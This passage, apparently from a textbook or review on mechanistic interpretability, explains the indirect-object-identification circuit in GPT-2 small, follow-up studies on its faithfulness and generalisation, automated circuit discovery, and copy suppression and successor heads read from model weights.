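Ordinary patching changes a head's output for every later part of the model. If the answer changes, the head may have acted on the logits directly or through any number of later heads. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to separate these possibilities. It tests the connection from one sending head to a chosen receiver, such as the queries of a later head:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and on its comparison prompt, and save the output of every head.
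2. Run the original prompt again. Give the sending head its output from the comparison prompt, and freeze all other heads at their original outputs. Let the MLP layers and normalisation recompute.
3. Record the value that the receiver would now have.
4. Run the original prompt a last time with only the receiver set to that value. Let everything after it recompute.
5. Measure how far the logit difference has moved, averaged over more than 200 pairs of prompts.

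Because step 2 freezes the other heads, the change can reach the receiver only through the residual stream and the MLP layers. A large drop in the logit difference means the model relies on this connection.

### Tracing the circuit backwards

Wang and colleagues started with the logits as the receiver. At the last token, three heads in layers 9 and 10 clearly raised the logit difference and two heads in layers 10 and 11 lowered it. The three helpful heads gave "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.59, and the more they attended to a name, the more they raised its logit. The researchers called these three heads name mover heads.

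To find out why name movers attend to Mary and not to John, Wang and colleagues made the name movers' queries the receiver and found four heads in layers 7 and 8 that affect them. At the last token, these heads attend mainly to the second "John". Patching them made the name movers attend more to the first "John", so these heads normally inhibit attention to the subject. Wang and colleagues called them S-inhibition heads, with S for subject.

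The S-inhibition heads depend on what earlier heads wrote at the second "John". Some of these earlier heads attend to the first "John". Others are induction heads, which attend to the token just after it and rely on previous-token heads as usual. An induction head's output usually predicts the next token, but here it signals to the S-inhibition heads that John is a repeated name and where the first "John" was.

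The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. In the table, 9.6 stands for head 6 in layer 9, counting both from zero.

| Class | Heads | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" to the next token |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Send a similar signal by attending to the token after the first "John" |
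| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Pass the signal to the last token and steer name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Matter mainly after the name movers are knocked out |

The S-inhibition heads could send the name "John", the position of the first "John", or both. Wang and colleagues separated the two by patching in outputs from prompts with other names or with the two positions swapped. The logit differences were as follows:

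| Information about the name | Original position | Swapped position |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Swapped | 1.77 | −3.16 |

A simple sum fits these results with an average error of 7% of the original logit difference:

$$2.31\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{tok}}$$

$S_{\text{pos}}$ is 1 for the original position and −1 for the swapped one. $S_{\text{tok}}$ is 1 for the original name, 0 for a random name and −1 for the swapped name. Position matters more than twice as much as the name. Adding text before the sentence made no difference, which suggests that the signal encodes the distance between the two Johns rather than their absolute positions.

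### What the weights confirmed

The clearest test of the weights measured whether the name movers copy the names they attend to. Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at a name after the first MLP layer, multiplied it by the head's OV matrix, and applied the final normalisation and unembedding. This gives the logits the head would produce if it attended only to that name. The same name was among the top five tokens in more than 95% of 1,000 samples, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The negative name movers instead suppress the name they attend to. With the sign of their OV matrix reversed, they scored 98%, compared with 12% for an average head.

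This is close to the OV table of a one-layer model, except that the input has already passed through the first layer. It shows, without any IOI prompt, that the copying works for names in general. The rest of the account depends on running the model. Wang and colleagues say they had no time to check from the weights whether the duplicate-token heads' QK matrices match identical tokens, whether their OV matrices copy positions, or whether the induction heads show the expected K-composition.

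They also left the MLP layers running throughout. Knocking out any single MLP layer except the first did little damage, but knocking out all the later ones together left the model unable to do the task. The circuit therefore describes only the attention heads' part of the computation.

### Three tests of the circuit

The first test, faithfulness, compared the circuit with the full model. With every other head knocked out, the circuit's logit difference was 0.46 below the model's 3.56, so it retained 87%. A smaller circuit of 13 heads, without the backup and negative heads, came within 0.1 of the model's logit difference. By faithfulness alone, the smaller circuit would therefore be better, even though it leaves out half of the larger circuit's heads.

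Wang and colleagues designed the completeness test to catch such omissions. If a model has two independent mechanisms that each give the right answer, a circuit containing only one will still look faithful. But if we remove that mechanism from both the circuit and the model, the circuit stops working and the model doesn't. They therefore removed the same set of heads from both and compared the logit differences. The 26-head circuit stayed close to the model when they removed random sets or whole classes of heads, but the smaller circuit did not. But when they searched for the most damaging sets, they found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. Most of these sets mixed several classes and had no obvious meaning, so the circuit is incomplete in ways they don't explain.

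To pass the minimality test, a head had to affect the result after some other set of heads was removed. All 26 passed, but some changed the result by only about 1% of the original logit difference.

Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict a weakness. If the model finds the answer by avoiding the repeated name, it should make more mistakes when both names are repeated. Adding a sentence about Mary between the two clauses raised the share of wrong answers from 0.7% to 23.4%. Adding a similar sentence about John lowered it to 0.4%, so the extra text alone did not cause the errors.

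### Narrow channels between heads

Path patching shows that an S-inhibition head affects a name mover, but not which part of its output carries the signal. Merullo and colleagues looked for that part in the weights. They first tried the composition score, but in GPT-2 small, heads known to work together did not reliably score higher than random pairs. So they split each head's matrix with singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

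$$W_{OV} = \sum_{k} s_k \, u_k v_k^\top$$

Each piece reads a single direction $v_k$ and writes a single direction $u_k$, with strength $s_k$. A head in GPT-2 small has 64 of them. For Q-composition with a later head, the score of one piece simplifies to

$$c_k = \frac{\lVert W_{QK}^\top u_k \rVert}{\lVert W_{QK} \rVert_F}$$

The strength cancels, so $c_k$ measures only how well the later head's queries read that direction. The squared score of the whole head is the average of the $c_k^2$, weighted by $s_k^2$, so many weak connections can hide a strong one. For example, if a head has 64 equally strong pieces, one with a score of 0.3 and the rest at the chance level of 0.036, the whole head scores only 0.052.

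The split made the connections much easier to see. Each S-inhibition head had one piece that stood out in its connection to name mover 9.9. For head 8.6, this piece scored five standard deviations above the average. Duplicate-token head 3.0 connected to the S-inhibition heads mainly through two pieces. Merullo and colleagues call these one- and two-dimensional routes communication channels.

To check that the model uses them, they then set one $s_k$ to zero, rebuilt the head's value and output matrices, and ran the model on the IOI task. Their inhibition score is the name mover's attention to "Mary" minus its attention to the first "John". Removing the top-scoring piece from a single S-inhibition head generally lowered the inhibition score by 7–14%, although removing the one in head 7.3 had little effect. When they kept only the best-connected piece of each S-inhibition head, the score fell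 from about 0.7 to 0.3. When they kept only each head's strongest piece instead, it fell to 0.04, so the channel is evidently not the direction in which a head writes most strongly.

Merullo and colleagues also replaced a head's whole output with a multiple of one channel direction. For head 8.10, a multiple of one sign made the name mover avoid the first name in the sentence, and a multiple of the opposite sign made it avoid the second, regardless of which name was the right answer. The direction came from the weights and contained nothing about the names in the prompt, so it must encode position. This agrees with the position signal that Wang and colleagues had inferred by patching.

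Merullo and colleagues could find much of the IOI circuit without running the model, by starting from one known piece of head 7.9 and following high scores. But they took that starting point from the earlier study, and the scores show which heads connect but not what those heads do. Their singular value method also found no clear channel for K-composition between a previous-token head and an induction head. It does not apply directly to queries and keys in models with rotary position encoding, because the QK matrix then varies with distance. A later section covers 2026 work that recovered the circuit again from a different decomposition of the weights.

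### Backup heads and the effect of ablation

When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, though they had expected the model to fail. Other heads now raised the logit of "Mary", and they called the eight most important of these backup name movers. Four of the eight already behaved much like name movers before the knockout. The other four behaved in more varied ways, such as attending equally to both names.

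Because other heads compensate, ablation understates the name movers' importance. Path patching avoids this problem when it measures a head's direct effect on the logits, because it freezes the other heads so they cannot compensate. For the same reason, it would not have revealed the backup heads. Researchers need both measurements to see what a head normally does and what the model can do without it.

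Why the model compensates is less clear. Wang and colleagues guessed that the cause was dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the model. Later work points to several mechanisms:

- McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, attributed 39% of the compensation to the two negative name movers. These heads lower the logit of whatever name the model is about to predict. Without the name movers, they have less to suppress. The backup heads work differently.
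- *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that normalisation contributes too. Removing a head's output can shrink the residual stream, and dividing by a smaller number then amplifies everything else. The size of the compensation varied a lot between prompts.
- Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that compensation is already present in normal runs.

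Ahmad and colleagues varied the signal from an important component in steps instead of deleting it. Let $\lambda$ be 1 for its normal value, 0 for the midpoint between two contrasting prompts, and −1 for its value on the other prompt. If later parts switched on only when the signal was lost, their contribution $E$ should stay constant and then rise. They found a nearly straight line instead:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

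Seven of the ten IOI heads that the intervention could reach fitted this pattern, all with a negative $\gamma$. These heads push against the signal even in the intact model and stop when the signal is removed, so "backup" is a misleading name for at least some heads. But the other three did not fit the pattern, and the main experiments used a different task, judging whether statements are true.

### Why 87% is not a fixed number

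In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) retested the same circuit with small changes in method. Wang and colleagues had described connections between heads but tested the circuit by knocking out whole heads. Knocking out connections instead raised the score, and with the token positions the circuit specifies, the median was well above 100%. Knocking out heads at every position lowered it. Replacing outputs with values from a single comparison prompt gave lower scores than replacing them with averages. Some combinations of these methods gave scores below zero, which would mean the circuit prefers "John".

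The circuit's score also depends on when we average. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so the circuit scores 100%. If we instead compute a percentage for each prompt and then average, we get 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Wang and colleagues used the first method, and Miller and colleagues got much higher scores with the second. Miller and colleagues also found that scores varied widely between prompts, so the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences.

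The scores are still meaningful, but different ablations test different tasks. Setting outputs to zero removes the information that a name should come next, so the circuit has to work that out as well as choose the name. Replacing outputs with their averages over prompts with three names supplies this information, so the circuit only has to choose the name. A faithfulness score therefore needs to come with a precise statement of the task and the ablation. Miller and colleagues recommend that researchers who describe a circuit as a set of connections also test it by removing connections.

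### Beyond the original sentences

The original prompts are all very similar, even with 15 templates. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried sentences in which both names repeat. An algorithm that removes repeated names should have no answer left. The logit differences were:

| Prompt | Full model | Original circuit | Circuit with added connections |
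|---|---|---|---|
| Mary once, John twice | 3.48 | 3.12 | not needed |
| Mary twice, John twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| Mary three times, John twice | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The original circuit outperformed the model on sentences that it should not have been able to solve. This happened because the knockout removed the paths to the duplicate-token heads from every repeated name except the second "John". The circuit therefore received evidence only that John was repeated, which revealed the answer.

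Nainani and colleagues then found that the circuits the model uses on these sentences contain the same 26 heads, with 10 or 20 extra connections from the repeated "Mary". These circuits recovered 77% and 78% of the model's logit difference. The heads are therefore useful beyond the original format, but the three-step algorithm of finding names, removing repeated ones and giving the remaining name is too simple.

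Merullo and colleagues found that, in ordinary web text, the S-inhibition heads are also active in lists, where the model has to avoid repeating an item. The researchers tested the model on a task in which a text lists several objects, repeats all but one, and leaves the model to name the missing one. When they set three channels to values chosen for the position of the right answer, accuracy with three objects rose from 64% to 86%. Because they had to know that position beforehand, the result shows that the channels can select an item from a list, but not that the model can set them correctly by itself.

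The model's mistakes are a harder test of the circuit. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026), GPT-2 small chose the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 prompts. When everything outside the 26-head circuit was replaced with average values, the circuit gave the same answer as the model on 99.5% of the prompts the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those it got wrong. In most of these cases, the circuit chose the right name. An average over all the prompts would hide this because the model makes so few errors.

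Zhang and colleagues searched for the missing parts and restored 63 combinations of head and token position. On new prompts, the circuit then reproduced 75.1% of the errors, up from 14.2%, while agreement on correct answers fell only from 99.3% to 98.9%. With random additions of the same kind, it reproduced at most 41.3% of the errors.

One missing influence was the object in the sentence. The added heads read words such as "bone" in "gave a bone to", which changed the signal from the S-inhibition heads. Replacing that information with what the heads would have read from "snack" corrected 107 of the 137 newly reproduced errors. The choice between two names thus depends partly on a word the algorithm does not use, and the original account explains the model's successes much better than its failures.

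### Do other models use the same circuit?

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, asked how few heads carry the answer at the last token. They ran the model on a prompt where the other name is correct, then copied the outputs of a set of heads from that run into the original run. They counted the set as sufficient if the model switched its answer more than 90% of the time. This test covers only the end of the circuit, so the sets are much smaller than 26 heads.

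GPT-2 small needed three heads. Five models of the same architecture, trained with one recipe but different random seeds, each needed two. All six models were about 99% accurate or better. The number of heads varied more across ten training runs of Pythia-160m. One head was enough in two runs, two heads in four and three heads in three, while the smallest set found in the remaining run had five. In one run, accuracy stayed above 94% from step 20,000 to the end of training, but the share of prompts on which the best single head was enough fell from a peak of 93% to 29%.

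Different models may carry out a similar computation with different sets of heads. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) looked for small subspaces of activations that control the answer in six models, including LLaMA-3.1 and Gemma-2. Reversing the signal in these subspaces reversed the answer in every model. Five of the models still usually picked the right name when the subspace was removed at either the second "John" or the last token, but they were near chance when it was removed at both. In GPT-2 small, these are the positions where the signal enters and leaves the S-inhibition heads. The result is consistent with a similar computation, but it doesn't show that the steps in between are the same.

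### Automated search and its benchmarks

Tracing the circuit by hand took many experiments, so researchers have tried to automate the search. The methods start with the full network of connections and look for those that matter:

- ACDC works backwards from the output, knocks out one connection at a time, and removes it permanently if the output hardly changes.
- Edge attribution patching estimates the effect of every connection at once, by multiplying the change in its activation by the gradient of the output measure. A refined version, EAP-IG, combines gradients from several points between the comparison prompt and the original.
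- Mask methods, such as subnetwork probing and Edge Pruning, learn which parts to keep by gradient descent.

Miller and colleagues showed that circuit-finding methods are hard to compare even when the right answer seems obvious. They used tiny transformers compiled from known programs. In one, a connection carries only position information, which is the same for every input. Setting it to zero breaks the model, but replacing it with the value from another input changes nothing. Earlier tests had counted the connection as part of the true circuit, so methods that left it out scored lower. When Miller and colleagues defined the reference circuit using the same kind of ablation as the search, all three methods they tested found it perfectly.

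Researchers have since built shared benchmarks such as *MIB* (2025), which fixes the models, tasks and comparison prompts, and measures faithfulness across circuits of different sizes. Attribution and mask methods did best on it. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which covers a competition based on MIB, reports further gains from combining several methods and from discarding components whose effects were unstable.

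Better faithfulness scores do not guarantee a better circuit. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) ran search methods with 30 random seeds per task and compared circuits of the same size found by the same method. The circuit with the higher faithfulness score sometimes did worse on new prompts. Zhang and colleagues found that automated IOI circuits, like the manual one, miss most of the model's errors. With everything outside the circuit set to average values, ACDC and Edge Pruning circuits reproduced fewer than 12% of those errors. EAP-IG's circuit reproduced 41.7%, but it had 6,498 connections, compared with 402 for ACDC's.

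A circuit's score also depends on the type of sentence. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) used edge attribution patching to find IOI circuits with 5% of GPT-2's connections. A circuit found on sentences where Mary comes first scored −0.12 on those sentences and 0.20 on sentences where John comes first. Because the circuit scored so low even on the sentences used to find it, its failure on others is weak evidence about whether the model's mechanism generalises.

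A single score can be misleading, so the software toolkit *CircuitKIT* (2026) evaluates circuits on six measures, including stability across different samples of prompts. Sampling error is a problem even for simple claims, such as that a certain number of heads is sufficient. In tests by He and colleagues, the best set of that many heads fell half a percentage point short of the threshold for sufficiency. Estimates from 100 prompts wrongly supported the claim 38% of the time, and estimates from 2,000 prompts still did so 16% of the time.

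These methods return a list of connections, and people still do most of the work of explaining what each part does. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) introduced the first benchmark for AI agents that attempt this step. The IOI circuit is now a poor test for them because it is so well known that an agent may remember the right explanation from its training data. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), GPT-5 describes the name movers, S-inhibition heads and induction heads when asked about the circuit, though it wrongly credits the work to Anthropic.

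## Copy suppression and successor heads: reading one head at a time

Researchers can also start from one head, rather than from one task as in the previous section, and study what it does across all the text a model reads. This is harder in one respect, because a head that copies names in one kind of sentence may do something else in another. Two studies from 2023 tried this on pretrained models, using the OV and QK tables as their main evidence. Later work has tried to label every head in a model from its weights.

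### A head that suppresses copying

Two heads in GPT-2 small's name circuit attend to the right answer and lower its logit, which seems to do the model only harm. McDougall and colleagues studied one of them, head 10.7, on ordinary web text. They found that it mostly does the following, here for the text "All's fair in love and":

1. Earlier layers copy a word from the text and predict "love".
2. Head 10.7 attends from "and" back to "love", because the model is about to predict that word.
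3. The head lowers the logit of "love", which makes "war" more likely.

They call this copy suppression. In the name task, the copied word happens to be the right answer, so suppressing it looks like a mistake.

To measure how common copy suppression is, the paper samples from the 5% of positions where the head matters most, which account for half of the head's total reduction in the model's loss. In 80% of the sample, a token from the text met three conditions, one for each step of copy suppression: it was among the model's top ten predictions just before the head, it was one of the two tokens the head attended to most, and it was among the ten tokens whose logits the head lowered most. Across all positions, the head hurts the model's predictions almost as often as it helps them, though it helps on average.

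Copy suppression may also explain behaviour that researchers had described separately. Olsson and colleagues had noticed heads that do the opposite of induction: they find a repeated sequence and lower the logit of the token that would continue it. Head 10.7 does this more strongly than any other head in GPT-2 small on repeated random tokens. *Tracing Facts or just Copies* (2025) lists the same two negative heads as the most interesting heads in GPT-2 for favouring a known fact over an answer copied from the prompt. A head that suppresses copies would have that effect without storing any facts.

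### The effective embedding

The tables for a one-layer model start from the embedding matrix $W_E$. This doesn't work well for GPT-2 small, which uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens ($W_U = W_E^\top$). The direct path $W_E^\top W_E$ is therefore symmetric, so "Barack" raises the logit of "Obama" exactly as much as "Obama" raises the logit of "Barack". Tokens also strongly predict themselves. English text has neither property, so some later part of the model has to break the symmetry.

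The first MLP layer seems to do much of this work. McDougall and colleagues compute its output for each token alone, with attention switched off, and use this "effective embedding" in place of the original embedding. When they deleted the original embedding from the residual stream just after the first MLP layer, the average loss over 3,000 documents fell from 3.047 to 3.044, so the later layers evidently don't depend on it.

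Multiplying weights through a nonlinear layer normally gives misleading results, but here the layer's input can take only about 50,000 values, one for each vocabulary entry. One can compute the output for every token once and use the results as the columns of a new embedding matrix, $\text{MLP}_0(W_E)$. The OV table becomes

$$W_U W_{OV}\, \text{MLP}_0(W_E)$$

This requires running one layer of the model, but no example text.

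### Reading the two tables

If head 10.7 suppresses whatever it attends to, the diagonal of its OV table should be strongly negative. For 84.7% of tokens in the vocabulary, the token's own logit is among the ten that the head lowers most when attending to it. Many of the exceptions are function words such as "of", "that" and "the", which there is little reason to copy. The table also predicts the head's behavior in real text. When the head gave a token more than 10% of its attention, that token was among the ten most suppressed in 78% of cases. When another token was suppressed even more, it was a close variant 90% of the time, such as a plural or capitalized form.

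The QK table needs a different input on the query side. The head should respond to the token that the model is about to predict, whatever the current token is. When the model is about to predict "love", the stream points partly along the unembedding vector for "love", since that is what gives "love" a high logit. McDougall and colleagues therefore used unembedding vectors as queries and effective embeddings as keys:

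$$W_U W_{QK}\, \text{MLP}_0(W_E)$$

The diagonal entry is the largest in 95.7% of the rows. So when the model predicts "love", the head attends more to an earlier "love" than it would to any other token in the vocabulary.

Because GPT-2 small uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, the head might simply be matching identical tokens, as duplicate-token heads do. To test this, McDougall and colleagues rebuilt the table with effective embeddings on both sides, so that it described a match between the current token and an earlier copy. The diagonal stood out much less than in the first table, whereas for a duplicate-token head it stood out more.

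### How much of the head this explains

A head can have the right tables and still spend most of its effort on something else. McDougall and colleagues tested this by deleting everything the head does except copy suppression:

- On the output side, they kept only the part of each attended token's contribution that lowers the logit of that same token.
- On the attention side, they kept only the contributions from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly. They replaced the others with averages.

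They then measured how far the model's predictions moved, using KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. If $D_{\text{kept}}$ is the average shift when only copy suppression remains, and $D_{\text{removed}}$ is the shift when the head's whole direct effect on the logits is replaced by its average, the share explained is

$$1 - \frac{D_{\text{kept}}}{D_{\text{removed}}}$$

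The two restrictions together preserved 76.9% of the head's effect. The output restriction alone preserved 81.1%, and the attention restriction alone preserved 95.2%. In the 1% of positions where the head mattered most, the two together preserved 88.1%.

Copy suppression accounts for 82% of head 10.7's average effect on the loss, but only 45% if one counts the size of each change, whether it raised or lowered the loss. The two restrictions also preserved more than half of the effect of many other heads in the last three layers, although head 10.7 scored highest when they were combined.

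The 76.9% also relies on the attention weights from the real run, which the test filters but doesn't recompute. A stricter test computed the attention to each token only from the part of the query along that token's unembedding vector. That test preserved 25%. Adding related words and fitting a scale and an offset for every token raised the figure to 61%. The QK table therefore identifies which tokens match, but something else in the queries affects the attention, and McDougall and colleagues don't know what it is.

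### Copy suppression and self-repair

Copy suppression explains part of the self-repair described in the previous section, in which other heads in the name circuit compensate for removed ones. When the name movers are removed, the negative heads have less to suppress. McDougall and colleagues tested this by replacing only the input that the negative heads receive from the name movers, using values from prompts with unrelated names. Head 10.7 had attended much more to the right name than to the wrong one, but after the replacement the gap in attention was only 0.08. For the other negative head, the gap was close to zero.

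Backup heads react in the opposite way. They raise the logits of the names they attend to, but a name mover's output makes them attend less to the name it has just copied. McDougall and colleagues could see both reactions in the weights by following a name mover's output into a later head's queries:

$$\big(W_{OV}^{\text{mover}}\, \text{MLP}_0(W_E)\big)^\top\, W_{QK}^{\text{later}}\, \text{MLP}_0(W_E)$$

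They computed this table for 141 names. Negative heads scored high on its diagonal, where the copied name and the attended name are the same, while backup heads scored low. But the table doesn't show which part of the name mover's output carries the signal. Removing the component along the correct name's unembedding vector hardly changed most backup heads, and even for head 10.7 the rest of the output mattered slightly more.

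### Why models suppress copies

McDougall and colleagues offer three possible reasons why copy suppression heads form. The heads might keep the model from becoming too confident, since training heavily penalizes confident wrong predictions. Removing the direct effect of head 10.7 turned GPT-2 small from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident. The heads might also correct crude copying by earlier layers, or counteract the tendency of tokens to predict themselves when the embedding and unembedding share a matrix. This third reason can't fully explain copy suppression, because a weaker form also occurs in Pythia models, which have separate matrices.

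The second reason implies that copying should develop first. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) traced name-suppressing heads back through training in models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. When the models were worst at choosing the right name, other parts were already writing the repeated name and hurting performance, and suppression developed later. This fits the idea that suppression corrects for copying, but the study selected its heads by ablation on name sentences, so they may not suppress copies in general.

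Small models trained to sort lists are harder to reconcile with the idea that copy suppression responds to mistakes. In *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025), the suppressing head works in parallel with the copying head and can't read its output, so it can't be reacting to that head's mistakes. It seems only to fine-tune the copying head's effect.

### From "Monday" to "Tuesday"

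In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) also used the effective embedding to find heads whose OV table maps an item in a sequence to the next one. Such a head gives "Tuesday" the highest logit of any day in the column for "Monday", and "3" the highest logit of any number in the column for "2".

Their successor score is the share of tokens for which this works, across eight sequences: the numbers up to 200, number words, ordinals such as "first", days, months, abbreviations of both, and letters. They call a head a successor head if it scores above one half. The test is fairly lenient, because "Tuesday" only has to score higher than the other days, not the rest of the vocabulary.

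Successor heads appeared in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters, though not in every model (GPT-2 Large has none). In Pythia-1.4B, head 12.0 scored eight times as high as the next-highest head. The head itself computes the successor, since the first MLP layer's output doesn't contain it. When Gould and colleagues decoded next-token predictions directly from that output, they got the successor less than 1% of the time, and mostly found common continuations such as "time" after "first".

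### Features for the last digit

To find out how one matrix can handle numbers, months and ordinals, Gould and colleagues decomposed the effective embeddings with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild each vector from a few directions out of a set of 512. For each number, they found the direction whose removal most reduced the probability of its successor.

Numbers with the same last digit tended to share this direction. On average, the most common direction in each group applied to 58.5% of its members. Taking that direction from each group gives ten features, $f_0$ to $f_9$, one for each last digit. Applying $W_U W_{OV}$ to $f_2$, for instance, raises the logits of 3, 13, 23 and so on.

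An autoencoder can introduce patterns of its own, so they looked for the same directions with a second method. They trained a linear classifier to predict the last digit of numbers from their effective embeddings. The classifier's directions were similar to the autoencoder's features, with an average cosine of 0.71. The classifier also gave the correct remainder modulo 10 for 94 of 102 unseen tokens from other sequences, such as "February" and "twelve". Three of the eight errors were days of the week.

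If the head uses these features, swapping one for another should change the answer. Gould and colleagues took the vector for "fifth", removed $f_5$ and added $f_7$:

$$\text{MLP}_0(W_E(\text{fifth})) - k f_5 + k f_7$$

The factor $k$ matches the strength of the feature in the original vector. The result should behave like "seventh", and the head did map it to "eighth". When the new digit was larger than the old one, such swaps worked in 89% of cases for the numbers 20 to 29 and 53% for months. Swaps to a smaller digit mostly failed. For the numbers 20 to 29, two thirds of them gave an answer that was ten too high.

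The OV table suggests why. The head raises the logits of larger numbers in general, not just the next one. The ten features don't show this preference, so the head must also read some other information about size. The swaps also failed for days and letters, so the features explain only part of what the head does, even on succession tasks.

In a second experiment, Gould and colleagues tried to separate a token's position in its sequence from the sequence it belongs to. They trained a linear map for each, then combined the position of one token with the sequence of another. For example, the position from "two" and the sequence from "January" should give "February". A decoder identified the result correctly for every pair in a held-out set. But a direction that a decoder can read is not always the one that the successor head uses. When they passed the combined vectors through the head, it gave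 the right successor for only 90% of them. For Roman numerals, which the maps had never seen, the figure was 12.5%, even though the decoder had failed only on I, V and X, which are also letters.

Later work supports the broader idea that language models store numbers in pieces. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) summarises evidence that models represent a number's remainders after division by 2, 5, 10 and 100. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) finds that models process simple sums digit by digit. According to *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), Llama uses base-10 addition even for cyclic concepts.

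### Successor heads in ordinary text

Gould and colleagues then measured what head 12.0 contributes on 128 passages from the Pile, a large collection of training text. They replaced the head's direct effect with an average and checked where predictions got worse. Counting accounted for 38% of the head's benefit. Copying earlier tokens, predicting a larger item in a sequence, and completing acronyms, as when the head attends to "Defense" and the model predicts "OSD", together accounted for about a third. The remaining 29% fitted none of these categories.

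On 64 passages where the next token continued a numbered list, removing head 12.0 lowered the correct token's logit more than removing any other head. The head therefore usually matters when the text calls for counting, although most of the cases where it matters involve something else. An OV table restricted to days, months and numbers would not reveal the acronym behavior.

### Labelling every head from its weights

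Both studies required a lot of work on a few heads. Amit Elhelo and Mor Geva automated the approach in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*. They began with 20 relations, such as country to capital, verb to past tense and English to Spanish, and collected a list $D_R$ of token pairs for each relation $R$. A head's score is the share of pairs $(s, t)$ for which $t$ is among the $k$ highest entries in the OV column for $s$:

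$$\phi_R = \frac{1}{|D_R|} \sum_{(s,t) \in D_R} \mathbb{1}\big[\,t \in \text{top-}k(s)\,\big]$$

For most relations, $k$ was 10, or 25 for the larger vocabulary of Llama-3.1. A head counted as implementing a relation if it scored at least 15%. Random matrices with the same average and spread as the real ones almost never reached that score. In GPT-2 xl, 5 of 1,200 did, compared with 250 of the trained heads. Reversing the sign of the table finds heads that suppress a relation.

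Elhelo and Geva applied this to six models, up to Llama-3.1 70B, and compared the scores with the heads' outputs when the models run on prompts such as "This is a document about England". In Llama-3.1 8B, when each head was forced to attend only to the last word, the correlation was above 0.7 for most relations but only 0.44 for matching workers to workplaces. The correlation was often similar with normal attention, but for mapping a word to its last letter it fell from 0.67 to 0.36.

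They also removed the highest-scoring heads and tested the models on questions that need the relation:

| Model and relation | Heads removed | Accuracy before | After | After removing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B, country to capital | 75 | 97% | 0% | 95% |
| Pythia 12B, year to next year | 56 | 92% | 0% | 87% |
| Pythia 12B, word to first letter | 150 | 91% | 34% | 87% |
| Llama-3.1 70B, country to capital | 118 | 84% | 29% | 85% |
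| Llama-3.1 70B, country to language | 133 | 96% | 90% | 96% |
| Llama-3.1 70B, noun to pronoun | 154 | 98% | 98% | 98% |

The Pythia results are strong evidence that the scores pick out heads the model uses. In the largest model, performance on some relations barely drops when these heads are removed, so other heads or the MLP layers must be able to supply the answer. Removing Pythia 12B's heads for comparatives such as "bigger" also lowered accuracy on unrelated tasks from 92% to 63%, so the damage isn't always specific to the relation.

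To find functions outside the fixed list, Elhelo and Geva also ranked tokens by how much each head's OV matrix lengthens their vectors, took the top 30, and listed the five highest entries in each token's column. They gave these lists to GPT-4o and asked it to describe any pattern. One head in Pythia 6.9B maps time periods to longer ones, such as "week" to "month" and "month" to "year". Another maps historical figures to dates, such as "Roosevelt" to "1943". A science fiction head in GPT-2 xl maps "Jedi" to "lightsaber".

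GPT-4o described a pattern for 62% of the 2,224 heads in these two models. Five graduate students checked 272 of the heads and agreed with GPT-4o 80% of the time about whether there was a pattern. In most of the disagreements, GPT-4o described a pattern that the students couldn't see, so the true share of heads with a pattern is probably closer to half. When there was a visible pattern, GPT-4o nearly always found it and rarely described it badly.

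Newer methods label parts of a head. *From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues, 2026) studies CLIP, a model that places images and text in one shared space. It uses singular value decomposition to split the OV matrix of each head in the last four layers of CLIP's image transformer into directions, and describes each direction as a sum of a few phrases. The phrases for the strongest direction of one head included "late december", "winterwear" and "barren trees in winter". The method needs no images, and researchers can weaken or strengthen a concept by changing the strength of its direction. Because the method favours phrases that resemble each other, it is partly responsible for how coherent the lists look. The separate check of how well the phrases reconstruct the direction therefore matters more than coherence.

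### What the OV table leaves out

All these labelling methods describe what a head writes if it attends to a given input, but not when it attends there. Head 8.11 in GPT-2 small copies 88% of the names that Elhelo and Geva tested, according to its OV table. When they ran the model on "This is a document about" followed by a name, the head copied only 23%. On a list in the style of "John->John; Donna->Donna", it copied 92%, so whether it copies a name depends on the context. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) writes small programs that imitate a head's attention pattern and tests them by substituting them for the head, but it derives the programs from behaviour rather than from the QK matrix.

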